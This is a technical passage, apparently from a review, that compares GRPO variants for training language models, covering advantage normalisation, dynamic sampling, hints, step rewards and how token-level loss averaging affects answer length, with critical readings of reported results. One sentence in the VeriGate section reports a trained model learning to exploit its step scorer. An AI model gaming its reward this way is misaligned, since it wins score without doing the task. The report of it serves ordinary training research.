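A group can contain a correct answer by luck, even when each guess is unlikely to be right. About a quarter of the problems have an integer between −10 and 10 as their answer. If a model that could not solve such a problem guessed evenly among those 21 numbers, 54% of its groups of 16 would contain at least one correct answer. GRPO would then give that answer a large advantage and strongly reinforce whatever mistaken reasoning came before it. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts by mistake gets the same advantage.

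To test whether this harms training, Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO's advantages with a rule called SignBalance, which gives every correct answer +1 and divides an equal negative total among the wrong ones. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH averaged 36.6% accuracy over eight benchmarks with SignBalance and 34.2% with GRPO. The gains were largest on multiple-choice tests, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH test problems, was lower with SignBalance (53.6%) than with GRPO (56.6%). For a 3-billion-parameter model on a different set of benchmarks, SignBalance raised the average from 42.8% to 43.8%.

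These results do not show that guessing was the problem. SignBalance multiplies all of a group's GRPO advantages by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which moves weight from hard questions to easy ones whether or not guessing is involved. A lone failure in a group of 16 gets an advantage of −15 instead of −3.87. DAPO keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation and still averaged 36.3% in the 0.5-billion-parameter comparison, almost as much as SignBalance. Very few MATH problems are multiple-choice, so GRPO training on them could rarely reward guessing among lettered options.

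### Failed answers that beat their group

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a wrong answer never has a positive advantage, because the group mean always lies between the two rewards. Graded rewards remove that guarantee. If most answers in a group fail badly, one that fails less badly scores above the mean, and GRPO makes that answer more likely.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO gave some wrong judgements positive advantages while training Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions, one correct and one not. The model rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward was 1 or 0.5, depending on the margin, if it rated the correct solution higher, and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one example, it rated the correct solution −1 and the wrong one 1, for a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so this wrong judgement had an advantage of +0.125 before scaling.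 In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of all rollouts were failures with positive advantages.

The cause is the subtraction of the mean, so dropping the division would not help. CoRPO instead stops the baseline from falling below a threshold for correctness, here 0:

$$b=\max\big(0,\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\big).$$

The mistaken judgement then gets −1. Early in training, the threshold replaced the mean for about 70% of rollouts, so the model learned mostly from examples of what to avoid.

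It is debatable whether reinforcing the better failures is a fault. Graded rewards exist to give credit for partial progress, and a judgement that is wrong by a small margin may be a step towards a correct one. A fixed baseline and the group mean also produce the same average gradient, up to a constant factor, but can lead to different training runs. Pushing down every sampled failure shifts probability to answers the model has not tried, whereas pushing up the best one concentrates probability on it.

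The measured differences are small. After training to judge code, GRPO averaged 67.1% accuracy on code against CoRPO's 65.5%, while CoRPO averaged 61.7% on mathematics against GRPO's 60.2%. After training on mathematics, GRPO led on mathematics by 1.5 points and CoRPO led on code by 0.2. Garg and colleagues interpret CoRPO's leads as better generalisation, but the test sets contained 196 coding and 157 mathematics examples, so leads of 1.5 points or less are weak support.

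### Advantages shrink as accuracy rises

As a model improves, more of its groups resemble the 7-of-8 case, in which each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.38. With 19 correct out of 20, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.23 and the single wrong one has −4.36. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, call this advantage contraction. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH and plotted the advantages of 2,000 answers at each of five difficulty levels, before training and at several points during it. As training progressed, more advantages clustered just above zero and fewer were large and negative.

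The contraction comes from subtracting the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation slows it, although Zhou and colleagues attribute the contraction partly to that division. When 19 out of 20 answers are correct, a correct answer's advantage is 0.23 with the division and $1-p = 0.05$ without it. The contraction is partly desirable, since a model that is right 95% of the time has little left to learn from another correct answer.

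They also report that gradients shrank during training. On the hardest level, the mean gradient size fell from 5.6 to 2.2 over 240 steps, but the median fell only from 2.95 to 2.08, so much of the drop in the mean came from a few huge values disappearing. If the measurement had included the advantages, answers from all-correct groups would have had a gradient of zero, but the smallest gradient in any of these samples was well above zero. The figures therefore probably reflect the model's growing certainty about each token more than the contraction.

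### The case for keeping the division

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes training maximise something other than accuracy, so it needs a justification if accuracy is the goal. One justification is that it evens out the noise between mixed groups. The squared advantages in any mixed group sum to $G$, so if the gradients of individual answers vary about equally, each mixed group adds about the same amount of noise to the update. Without the division, evenly split groups add more noise than lopsided ones, though they also carry more signal.

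In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge (2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards works as an adaptive step size. The objective curves more sharply for questions whose rewards vary more, so training should take smaller steps on them and larger steps on the others. Ge proves that, under mild conditions, this improves the guaranteed rate of convergence. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each question's own standard deviation did better than either not dividing or dividing every question by a common value. The advantage appeared in the middle of training, when questions differed most in how much their rewards varied.

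In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, the initially hardest quarter of questions reached an average success rate of 99% with division by $\sigma$ and 88% without it. Some of that gap may come from step size. Since $\sigma$ is never more than 0.5, removing the division at least halves every update unless a higher learning rate makes up for it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that in a group with one correct answer, removing it shrinks the advantages about threefold for groups of 8 and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. A comparison at a fixed learning rate may therefore favour the division simply because it trains faster.

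GRPO and Dr. GRPO reach almost the same accuracy in comparisons on language models. Wang and colleagues report averages of 34.24% for GRPO and 34.23% for Dr. GRPO with their smaller model, and 42.8% and 42.5% with the larger one. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on three models and found gaps of less than half a point, with Dr. GRPO ahead on two. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation but also changes how the loss averages over tokens, so these comparisons are less direct evidence about the division than Ge's experiment.

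Zhou and colleagues also tried giving more weight to questions of medium difficulty. They kept the division by the standard deviation but multiplied each group's update by $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of correct answers. A group with one correct answer out of eight then has 29% of the total weight of a group with four. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 30.4% to 31.3%, whereas it should have fallen if the extra weight on very hard and very easy questions were important. But two of the benchmarks were AIME contests with 30 problems each, so a gain of less than one point could easily be chance.

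## Ways to recover a signal when rewards are sparse

Researchers have tried to get more signal from sparse rewards by changing which rollouts the trainer uses, how it turns rewards into advantages, how much help the model gets with hard questions, and what the reward measures. Most of these changes require extra computation, so a gain per update can disappear when methods are compared by total tokens or hours.

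### Sampling until the batch is full

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, used in *DAPO*. Before updating the model, the trainer samples 16 answers to each question, discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws more questions until the batch is full.

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. It added five changes to plain GRPO one after another, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 by averaging over 32 attempts at each problem.

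| Training method (each row keeps the changes above it) | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Leave truncated answers out of the loss | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise very long answers | 41% |
| Use a token-level loss | 42% |
| Add dynamic sampling | 50% |

DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many training steps.

Dynamic sampling brings the largest gain, but the size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes were added. The higher clipping limit lets the probability of an unlikely token rise by 28% instead of 20% before its gradient vanishes. This kept the rollouts more varied, and varied rollouts are less likely to be all correct or all wrong. The effects of the two changes therefore overlap, and whichever was added first would be credited with the shared gain. The table also gives only one score per row,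 and eight points on a 30-problem contest is between two and three problems.

Dynamic sampling recovers no signal from the questions it discards. If two-thirds of groups have zero advantages, filling a batch of 256 takes about 768 questions, and the update is the same, apart from its scale, as the one GRPO would have computed from all 768. The method amounts to using a larger batch whose size adjusts automatically. It also keeps updates from shrinking late in training, as they would under plain GRPO, so it can act like a higher learning rate.

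How efficient dynamic sampling looks depends on whether one measures training time or generated tokens. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because generation mostly has to wait for the few longest answers anyway and the model needed fewer steps. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same number of generated tokens, including those in discarded groups. On small Qwen3 models, dynamic sampling finished 1.8 points below plain GRPO. Their answers were at most 768 tokens long, against about 20,000 in *DAPO*'s 32-billion-parameter run, so waiting for the longest answers probably mattered much less.

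### Choosing questions before answering them

Predicting which questions will produce mixed groups takes less compute. At each step, Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate questions and used a simple regression on the model's internal activations to predict its success rate on each. They trained on the six questions with predicted rates closest to 50%, plus two others chosen at random. The predictions require one pass of the model over the questions and no generated tokens.

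With the same number of tokens, the filter raised accuracy on held-out MATH problems by 1.7 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Four other models showed no significant gain on the same range of problems.

The number of mixed groups did not predict where the filter would help. The filter raised their share by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting with the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them. The gains appeared mainly where the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidate questions, so that choosing questions near a 50% success rate meant choosing easier ones than average. This rule correctly predicted the results of five of six preregistered tests. When the team aimed the filter at questions with a 25% success rate instead, accuracy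 was 2.8 points lower for the smaller model and 1.0 point lower for the larger one.

These results weaken the case for using the share of mixed groups to measure training quality. Most of the gain also came from faster learning early in training. With twice the training budget, the filter's lead on the smaller model shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, and plain GRPO with double the initial learning rate came within half a point of the filter on both models.

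### Giving hard questions more attempts

Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, varies the number of rollouts per question instead. It starts with eight for each question, from a shared budget that averages 16. If none of the eight is correct, it samples two more at a time until one is correct or the budget runs out. If some answers are correct but fewer than half, it keeps all the correct ones and an equal number of wrong ones.

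When a group's answers are still all correct or all wrong, AERO replaces the mean reward with $(c+1)/(n+2)$, where $c$ is the number of correct answers out of $n$. With eight wrong answers, the baseline is 0.1 instead of 0, so each answer gets a small negative advantage. With eight correct answers, the baseline is 0.9 instead of 1, so each answer gets a small positive advantage.

On average, AERO updates the model on 4.6 rollouts per question, compared with 16 for GRPO. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this shortened a training step from 34 minutes to 19 and cut computation by about half. All of the saving came from the updates, since both methods used the same amount of computation to generate answers. Average accuracy on mathematics was 34.5% for AERO and 34.0% for GRPO with this model, and 48.0% and 46.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The first difference could easily be chance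 ($p=0.28$) and the second is borderline ($p=0.05$), which suggests similar accuracy for about half the computation. The gain was clearer on coding problems, from 23.8% with GRPO to 26.4% with AERO.

Halving GRPO's group size takes about as much computation as AERO, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about two points. However, AERO's extra attempts produced a correct answer for only a minority of the failed questions, reducing the share of all-wrong groups from 33.6% to 26.1%.

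AERO also changes how much each group contributes to the update. If one answer in eight is correct, keeping only one of the seven wrong ones raises $\sigma$ in Bay and Yearick's formula from 0.33 to 0.5, which makes the update 50% larger. But the comparison is noisier because it uses one wrong answer instead of seven. A lucky guess on a hard question also gets the same weight as a success in an evenly split group.

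### A fixed reference point

The group mean is what makes the advantages in an all-wrong group vanish. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, replace it with a fixed reference point halfway between the two rewards:

$$A_i = 2R_i-1.$$

Every correct answer gets +1 and every wrong one −1, whatever happened in the rest of the group. This costs no extra generation.

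Pushing down eight wrong answers might seem uninformative, because it does not identify a right one. But the probabilities of all answers sum to one, so on average the lost probability goes partly to correct answers. Let $P$ be the chance of success. The average gradient of the log-probability over wrong answers is $-\nabla P/(1-P)$, and an advantage of −1 reverses its sign. All $G$ answers are wrong with probability $(1-P)^G$, so all-wrong groups contribute

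$$(1-P)^G\cdot\frac{\nabla P}{1-P}=(1-P)^{G-1}\,\nabla P=\frac1G\,\nabla\big[1-(1-P)^G\big].$$

The expression in the last brackets is pass@$G$, the chance that at least one of $G$ answers is correct. Nie and colleagues' theorem therefore means that all-wrong groups push pass@$G$ up. With $P=0.01$ and $G=8$, these groups contribute $0.93\,\nabla P$, nearly half of the method's total average update of $2\,\nabla P$.

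GRPO already follows this direction on average, though. Subtracting the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives an average update of $(1-1/G)\,\nabla P$, which points the same way. This update comes entirely from mixed groups, which are rare on hard questions but carry large advantages. The methods differ in the size and noise of their updates. When nearly every answer is wrong, giving each wrong answer −1 adds a lot of noise, which the baseline was meant to remove.

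The fixed reference nevertheless produced a large gain in accuracy. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with groups of four. In a logged run with the group mean as the baseline, 69% of groups had zero advantages. Over seven runs with each method, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 28.4% with the group mean and to 73.8% with the fixed reference. Increasing the group size to eight solved most of the problem without the fixed reference, as accuracy reached 81.7% with the group mean and 85.8% with the fixed reference.

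The 45-point gap may not reflect better reasoning. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, the untrained model scored 81.4% on a single sampled attempt, and the paper does not explain why it scored only 25.5% in the main test. A model that can already solve four-fifths of the questions may mostly need to learn the answer format the checker expects. The fixed reference's lead over the group mean was also much smaller in the separate test, at 93.2% to 85.3%.

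The method was also less stable. Its seven runs with groups of four scored between 64.6% and 90.1%. On MATH-500, the models trained with groups of eight scored an average of 29.3% with the fixed reference and 32.3% with the group mean. The three fixed-reference runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%.

### Weaker pushes against wrong answers

Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, instead reduce the influence of failures. Hysteretic Policy Optimization multiplies negative advantages by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and leaves positive ones unchanged. It also drops the division by the standard deviation and divides every rollout's loss by the average answer length. An adaptive version sets $\alpha$ to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, but never below 0.4 or above 1.

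The adaptive rule is meant to stop failures from dominating the update early in training, when they outnumber successes. But when failures are the majority, each one also has a smaller advantage in magnitude than each success. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +0.875 before scaling, and the seven wrong answers have −0.125 each, or −0.875 in total. Setting $\alpha=0.4$ shrinks the wrong answers' total to −0.35, so the method favours successes more than it restores a balance. The balance also depends on length, because longer answers contribute more tokens to the update when all answers share a common divisor.

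The team tested different values of $\alpha$ with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on TeleLogs, a task where the model diagnoses faults in 5G networks.

| Method | Average reward | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ | 0.71 | 16 |
| $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.77 | 225 |
| $\alpha=0.4$ | 0.76 | 471 |
| $\alpha=0.6$ | 0.83 | 653 |
| $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.82 | 715 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.72 | 696 |
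| Adaptive $\alpha$ | 0.84 | 686 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

The row for $\alpha=1$ includes the method's other changes, so those changes alone did not improve on GRPO. Ignoring failures entirely shrank the model's answers to 16 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning, yet the model scored nearly as well as GRPO did with 729-token answers.

On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, the adaptive method mostly sped up early learning. On puzzles with four numbers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this method scored 0.54 after 200 steps, compared with 0.40 when trained with GRPO, but both methods reached 0.58 after 1,000 steps. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adaptive method still scored higher than GRPO at the end, 0.65 to 0.58.

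HPO may make better use of rare successes, but it has no effect on groups in which every answer is wrong, because $\alpha$ times zero is zero. Neither HPO nor the fixed reference has beaten the other in a direct comparison, so it remains unclear whether failures should get more or less weight when successes are rare.

### Hints that fade

If the model cannot find a correct answer on its own, the trainer can show it part of a solution as a hint, but the model may learn to depend on the help. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RGPO, that adjusts the hint for each question and never includes it in the final training example.

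RGPO splits each reference solution into $N$ equal pieces and trains for $N+1$ passes through the data, the first without hints. After each pass, it adds a piece to a question's hint if all of the model's answers were wrong and removes one if at least one was right. On hinted questions, the model answers both with and without the hint. The answers without the hint go into ordinary GRPO. The trainer keeps a hinted answer only if it scores higher than every unhinted one, then trains the model to produce that answer from the original question alone.

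Suppose the model succeeds with probability $p$ without a hint and $s$ with one. With $K$ unhinted and $K_g$ hinted attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g},$$

compared with $1-(1-p)^{K+K_g}$ if no attempt has a hint. The first is larger exactly when $s>p$. The experiments with language models used four attempts of each kind. If $p$ is 1% and a hint raises the success rate to 20%, the chance of finding a correct answer rises from 7.7% to 61%. If a confusing hint lowers the success rate to 0.5%, the chance falls to 5.8%. With four unhinted attempts, hints tend to retreat once the model solves a question more than about 16% of the time, since at that point it is more likely than not to succeed at least once.

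Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems. The model's average score on four benchmarks was 16.1% before training, 19.7% after GRPO and 26.8% after RGPO. The best earlier method that uses hints reached 21.8%. RGPO had access to worked solutions, which plain GRPO does not use, so part of the gain comes from the extra data.

Checking the hinted answers was essential in a simulation that included reference solutions with systematic errors. The simulated model reached 99.5% on hard problems with RGPO. It reached only 12.8% when it trained directly on the flawed solutions, and about the same when RGPO skipped this check. When training always showed the full solution, the model learned to copy the answer and fell to 1%, chance level, when the solution was removed.

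The check covers only the reward, so it cannot rule out copying. A hint that reveals most of a solution may let the model reach the right answer with reasoning that doesn't support it, and RGPO would then train the model to write that reasoning without the hint. Making three passes through the data, as in the language-model experiments, makes this more likely because a question that stays unsolved gets half of the solution in the second pass and all of it in the third.

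### Scores for partial progress

A reward with more than two values can rank failed answers, so a group can provide a training signal even if it contains no success. Bansal and colleagues built such a reward for their model that rewrites search queries. The reward combined a graded measure of how highly the search ranked useful passages with a rubric score from a language model. The team based the rubric's four criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the intent of the question, on experts' explanations of their judgements of about 100 rewrites.

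The graded search measure alone raised the share of groups with any difference in reward from 6.5% to 41.4%. Yet the trained model found an answer in the top three results for 71.94% of questions, almost the same as searching with the original question (71.91%). Adding the rubric raised the share of groups with differing rewards only slightly, to about 44%, but raised the success rate to about 74%. What the scores measured therefore mattered at least as much as how often they differed, since a graded reward can provide a gradient without leading to better answers.

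In mathematics, finer scores usually come from a process reward model, a separate model that judges each step of a solution. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses one only when every answer in a group is wrong. Groups with both right and wrong answers get ordinary GRPO advantages. In an all-wrong group, each token gets the sum of the scores of its own step and all later ones, minus the group's average and divided by its standard deviation.

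VeriGate raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks from 24.8% to 27.8%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper's figures for these gains, about 20% and 12%, are averages of the relative improvements on each benchmark. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single benchmark, AMC.

Most of the benefit comes from using the step scores only in all-wrong groups. Without that restriction, VeriGate averaged 21.7%, below plain GRPO. A simpler method that multiplied the step scores into one score per answer reached 10.0% when it replaced the verifier in all groups, partly because the model learned to exploit the scorer. The same method reached 26.7% when limited to all-wrong groups, so giving each step its own credit added only about one point.

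Adding the scores of later steps to each step's own score may also favour longer answers. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, one with four steps and one with eight, and every step scores 0.5. The first step's total is 2 in the short answer and 4 in the long one. After subtracting the average total across all 12 steps, the two first steps have advantages of +0.08 and +2.08 before scaling, although their own scores are the same.

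### Whether finer scores repay their cost

One can also score a step without a separate model by stopping the answer after that step and letting the policy finish it several times. The share of correct completions estimates the chance of success from that point, and each step gets credit for how much it changes that estimate. This approximates the ideal step-by-step credit described earlier, but it takes a lot of sampling.

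Singh and colleagues tested this step reward in a study with 1,668 training runs on six models of up to 4 billion parameters. They cut each answer at five points and sampled four continuations from each. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with the step reward than with GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, so with equal tokens GRPO made 584 updates and the step reward made 50. In that comparison, accuracy with the step reward was 14.3 points lower than with GRPO.

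Token counts overstate the extra compute, because the trainer only generates the continuations and never computes updates from them. At equal training time, the method trailed GRPO by 7.8 points with four continuations per cut and by 2.2 points with one. The gaps narrowed in longer runs. When each method trained for as long as GRPO needed to use up its tokens, the version with four continuations was 3.3 points behind and the version with one was behind by 1.1, a gap that could be chance.

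Predicting the chance of success from the policy's internal activations removes the need for continuations. The better of two versions of this method finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO with the same number of tokens, but 0.7 points behind with the same training time. None of the finer rewards in the study beat GRPO at equal training time.

That is strong evidence against sampling continuations for every answer, at least for small models with short answers. It is less relevant to VeriGate, which uses a ready-made scorer and needs it only for all-wrong groups. But VeriGate's scorer has 7 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the smaller model it helped to train, so comparing accuracy alone ignores the substantial computing resources the scorer needs.

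### When the model never succeeds

All of these methods work poorly when the model has practically no chance of a correct answer. With a success rate $P$ of one in a million, dynamic sampling would need to draw about 62,500 groups of 16 on average to find one with both correct and wrong answers. With a fixed reference, every wrong answer still contributes a gradient, but the average gradient towards correct answers is proportional to $\nabla P$, which shrinks with $P$, so the update is mostly noise.

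In most experiments that start with a success rate at or near zero, training helps little. In Mroueh's 2025 run with plain GRPO, success hardly changed on questions the model had never solved. Nie and colleagues tried the fixed reference on a 2-billion-parameter model that almost never solved most of its training questions, and its accuracy was 17.4% both before and after training. Agrawal and colleagues trained only on questions that still had no correct answers after a full pass of GRPO. VeriGate's step scores gave the model a gradient, but correctness stayed close to zero, as it did with plain GRPO.

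The exception is the simulation by Phan and colleagues, in which GRPO stayed at 0.0% on hard problems and RGPO reached 99.5%. Hints can directly raise the chance of success because they add information the model lacks. RGPO accepted an average of only 7.4 hinted answers per run, which was enough because the same few difficult decisions recurred across the simulated problems. Real mathematics problems may have less in common. The language model in the main experiment also started far from zero, solving 39.8% of MATH-500 before training.

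## How averaging the loss over tokens favours longer or shorter answers

After computing an advantage for each answer in a group, the trainer combines the terms for thousands of tokens into a single loss. Original GRPO averages over each answer's tokens and then over answers, so it divides each answer's contribution by its length. DAPO and Dr. GRPO both drop that division, and both papers say it causes answers to grow without becoming more accurate. In other runs, however, removing the division made answers longer, so the formula alone does not determine the effect on length.

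### Three averages

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the term that token $t$ of rollout $i$ adds to the objective, which is its advantage times its probability ratio, after clipping. The trainer can average these terms in three ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{sequence-mean loss:}\quad & \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}\\
\text{token-level loss:}\quad & \frac1{\sum_{j}|o_j|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}\\
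\text{constant-divisor loss:}\quad & \frac1{G L}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}
\end{aligned}
$$

The original GRPO uses the sequence-mean loss, and DAPO uses the token-level loss. Dr. GRPO uses the constant-divisor loss, which divides by a fixed number $L$, such as the maximum answer length.

Suppose a group contains two correct answers, of 200 and 800 tokens, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. Half are correct, so the advantages are +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. With $L=1{,}000$, the weights are as follows.

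| Loss | Each token of a 200-token answer | Each token of an 800-token answer | Whole 200-token answer | Whole 800-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-mean | 1/800 | 1/3,200 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Token-level | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Constant-divisor | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The sequence-mean loss weights all four answers equally, so a token in a short answer has four times the weight of a token in a long one. The other two losses weight all tokens equally, which gives a long answer four times the weight of a short one.

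Within this group, the token-level and constant-divisor losses differ only by a factor of two, which matters little because the Adam optimiser largely cancels any overall factor. They differ more across groups. If a second group had answers ten times as long, DAPO's formula would give each of its tokens a tenth of the weight, because it divides by the group's own token count. A constant divisor would weight the tokens of both groups equally. Some programs instead average over all the tokens in the batch, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes. With a large batch, this is close to using a constant divisor.

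### What dividing by length rewards

Ignore clipping and the division by the standard deviation, and treat the group's mean reward $b$ as fixed. With the sequence-mean loss, each rollout then contributes

$$\frac{R_i-b}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

to the update, up to a constant. This is the ordinary policy gradient for a reward of $(R_i-b)/|o_i|$. In the group of four, where $b=0.5$, that reward is +0.0025 for the short correct answer, +0.0006 for the long correct one, −0.0006 for the long wrong one and −0.0025 for the short wrong one. The best outcome is to be right quickly, and the worst is to be wrong quickly.

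Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, describe this as a bias towards brevity in correct answers and towards length in wrong ones. The same reasoning applies partway through an answer. If the chance of success from some point on is $V$, regardless of the final length, then finishing after $n$ tokens has an expected reward of $(V-b)/n$. The model does best to finish soon if $V$ is above the group average $b$, and to keep writing if $V$ is below it.

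The effect on average length depends on how often the model succeeds. The positive and negative advantages in a group have the same total size, so if correct and wrong answers are about equally long, the push to shorten promising answers is about as strong as the push to lengthen failing ones. If the model could not tell the two apart, these pushes would cancel, as in the group of four. If it can partly tell them apart as it writes, average length should rise on hard questions, where most of its answers are failing, and fall on easy ones, where most are promising.

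With equal token weights, each token in a wrong answer receives the same penalty regardless of the answer's length, which removes the incentive to make wrong answers longer. Answers may still grow if longer ones are correct more often, but then the model earns more reward by writing more.

Equal weights also make training respond more strongly to what long answers do, good or bad. If the 800-token correct answer contains a useful check of an earlier step, each token of that check gets the same weight as a token in the 200-token answer, whereas the sequence-mean loss would give it a quarter of that weight. If the 800-token wrong answer repeats one sentence 20 times, equal weights discourage each repetition four times as strongly as the sequence-mean loss does.

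### Dr. GRPO's derivation and experiment

The case for equal token weights comes from the definition of the policy gradient. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[R]=\mathbb E\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big],$$

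for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled tokens. Every token appears once with full weight, and the formula contains no division by $|o|$. Dr. GRPO restores this sum and divides it by a constant. The price, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, is a noisier gradient. One long answer can now contribute thousands of full-sized terms.

The derivation also bears on a rival explanation in *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributes growing answer length mainly to GRPO giving every token of an answer the same credit, in combination with the scaling by length. Equal credit is crude, but it follows from the formula when the only reward comes at the end, and on average it favours neither long nor short answers. Of the two, only the scaling by length encourages the model to make failing answers longer.

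To test Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on MATH questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew under both methods while the reward was rising, but once it began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the two trained models were similarly accurate, but the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics also gave longer answers as its accuracy rose under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO curbed this growth in length.

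The shorter wrong answers are what we would expect from the incentive. But Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation as well as the division by answer length. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails. Answers to such questions are often long, so removing either division could have contributed. Answers also grew early in training under both methods, which suggests that some of the lengthening is unrelated to the averaging.

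Liu and colleagues found the same division by answer length in the PPO code of five open projects (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero), although PPO's formula sums over tokens without dividing by length. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every training example fills a context of fixed size. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both reported that answers grew under PPO, but because their code also divided by length, their results don't rule out the division in GRPO's formula as a cause of growth.

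It is unclear whether the same bias lengthened DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, because the objective in the revised DeepSeek-R1 paper has no factor of $1/|o|$.

### Opposite results from DAPO and Ring-Zero

*DAPO* also attributes unhealthy growth in answer length to the sequence-mean loss, but its argument is about the quality of long answers. The team found that excessively long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. The sequence-mean loss gives each token in a long answer little weight, so it barely discourages these faults and slows learning from long answers that reason well. In the team's runs, this loss let both answer length and entropy (the policy's uncertainty about the next token) rise too far. With the token-level loss, answers still grew, but training was more stable. The change added only one point to accuracy on AIME 2024, so the main evidence for it is how length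 and entropy behaved during training.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Ring-Zero*. They trained models from Ant Group's Ling family without human-written solutions, and compared the two losses on a 104-billion-parameter model. Answers grew substantially with what they call a token-level loss and stayed flat with the sequence-mean loss. They chose the token-level loss for the first stage of training because base models tend to write short answers and they wanted longer ones.

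The two set-ups differ in almost every respect.

| | *DAPO* | Tang and colleagues, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B | Ling-2.5-flash, 104 billion parameters, of which 7.4 billion are active for each token |
| Length limit | 20,480 tokens, with a penalty from 16,384 | Raised in steps from 4k to 64k tokens |
| Training data | About 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers | Simpler problems first, then harder ones |
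| Reward | +1 or −1, plus the length penalty | 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the right format |
| "Token-level" loss | Sum over tokens, divided by the group's token count | Plain sum over tokens |
| Clipping | Can remove a token's gradient | Caps a token's weight at 5 but keeps its gradient |
| KL penalty | None | Coefficient of 0.0001 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the growth to the stronger total gradient that long correct answers receive. This explanation is incomplete, because long wrong answers also receive a stronger gradient. Equal token weights should lengthen answers only if longer answers are correct more often, or if something else in the set-up favours them. Something else may have favoured them in this training, since answers also grew on questions that the model already solved.

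The plain sum may be part of the reason. It gives a question whose answers are ten times as long ten times the influence, whereas DAPO's divisor gives every group the same total weight. The questions with longer answers are probably the harder ones, where extra reasoning is most likely to help.

The KL penalty could also account for the flat lengths. In the first-stage formula, the penalty is a plain sum over tokens. If the comparison divided only the reward term by answer length, the penalty on a 4,000-token answer would have become 4,000 times stronger relative to the reward. The effective coefficient would have been 0.4 instead of 0.0001, which could by itself have kept the model close to its original short answers. It is unclear from the paper whether this happened.

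The effect also depends on what the model's long answers contain at the start of training. Giving the longest answers full weight teaches the model to avoid them if they are mostly repetition, and to write more of them if they are mostly careful attempts at hard problems. This would explain why the two results differ, but neither team tested it by changing only the model or the data.

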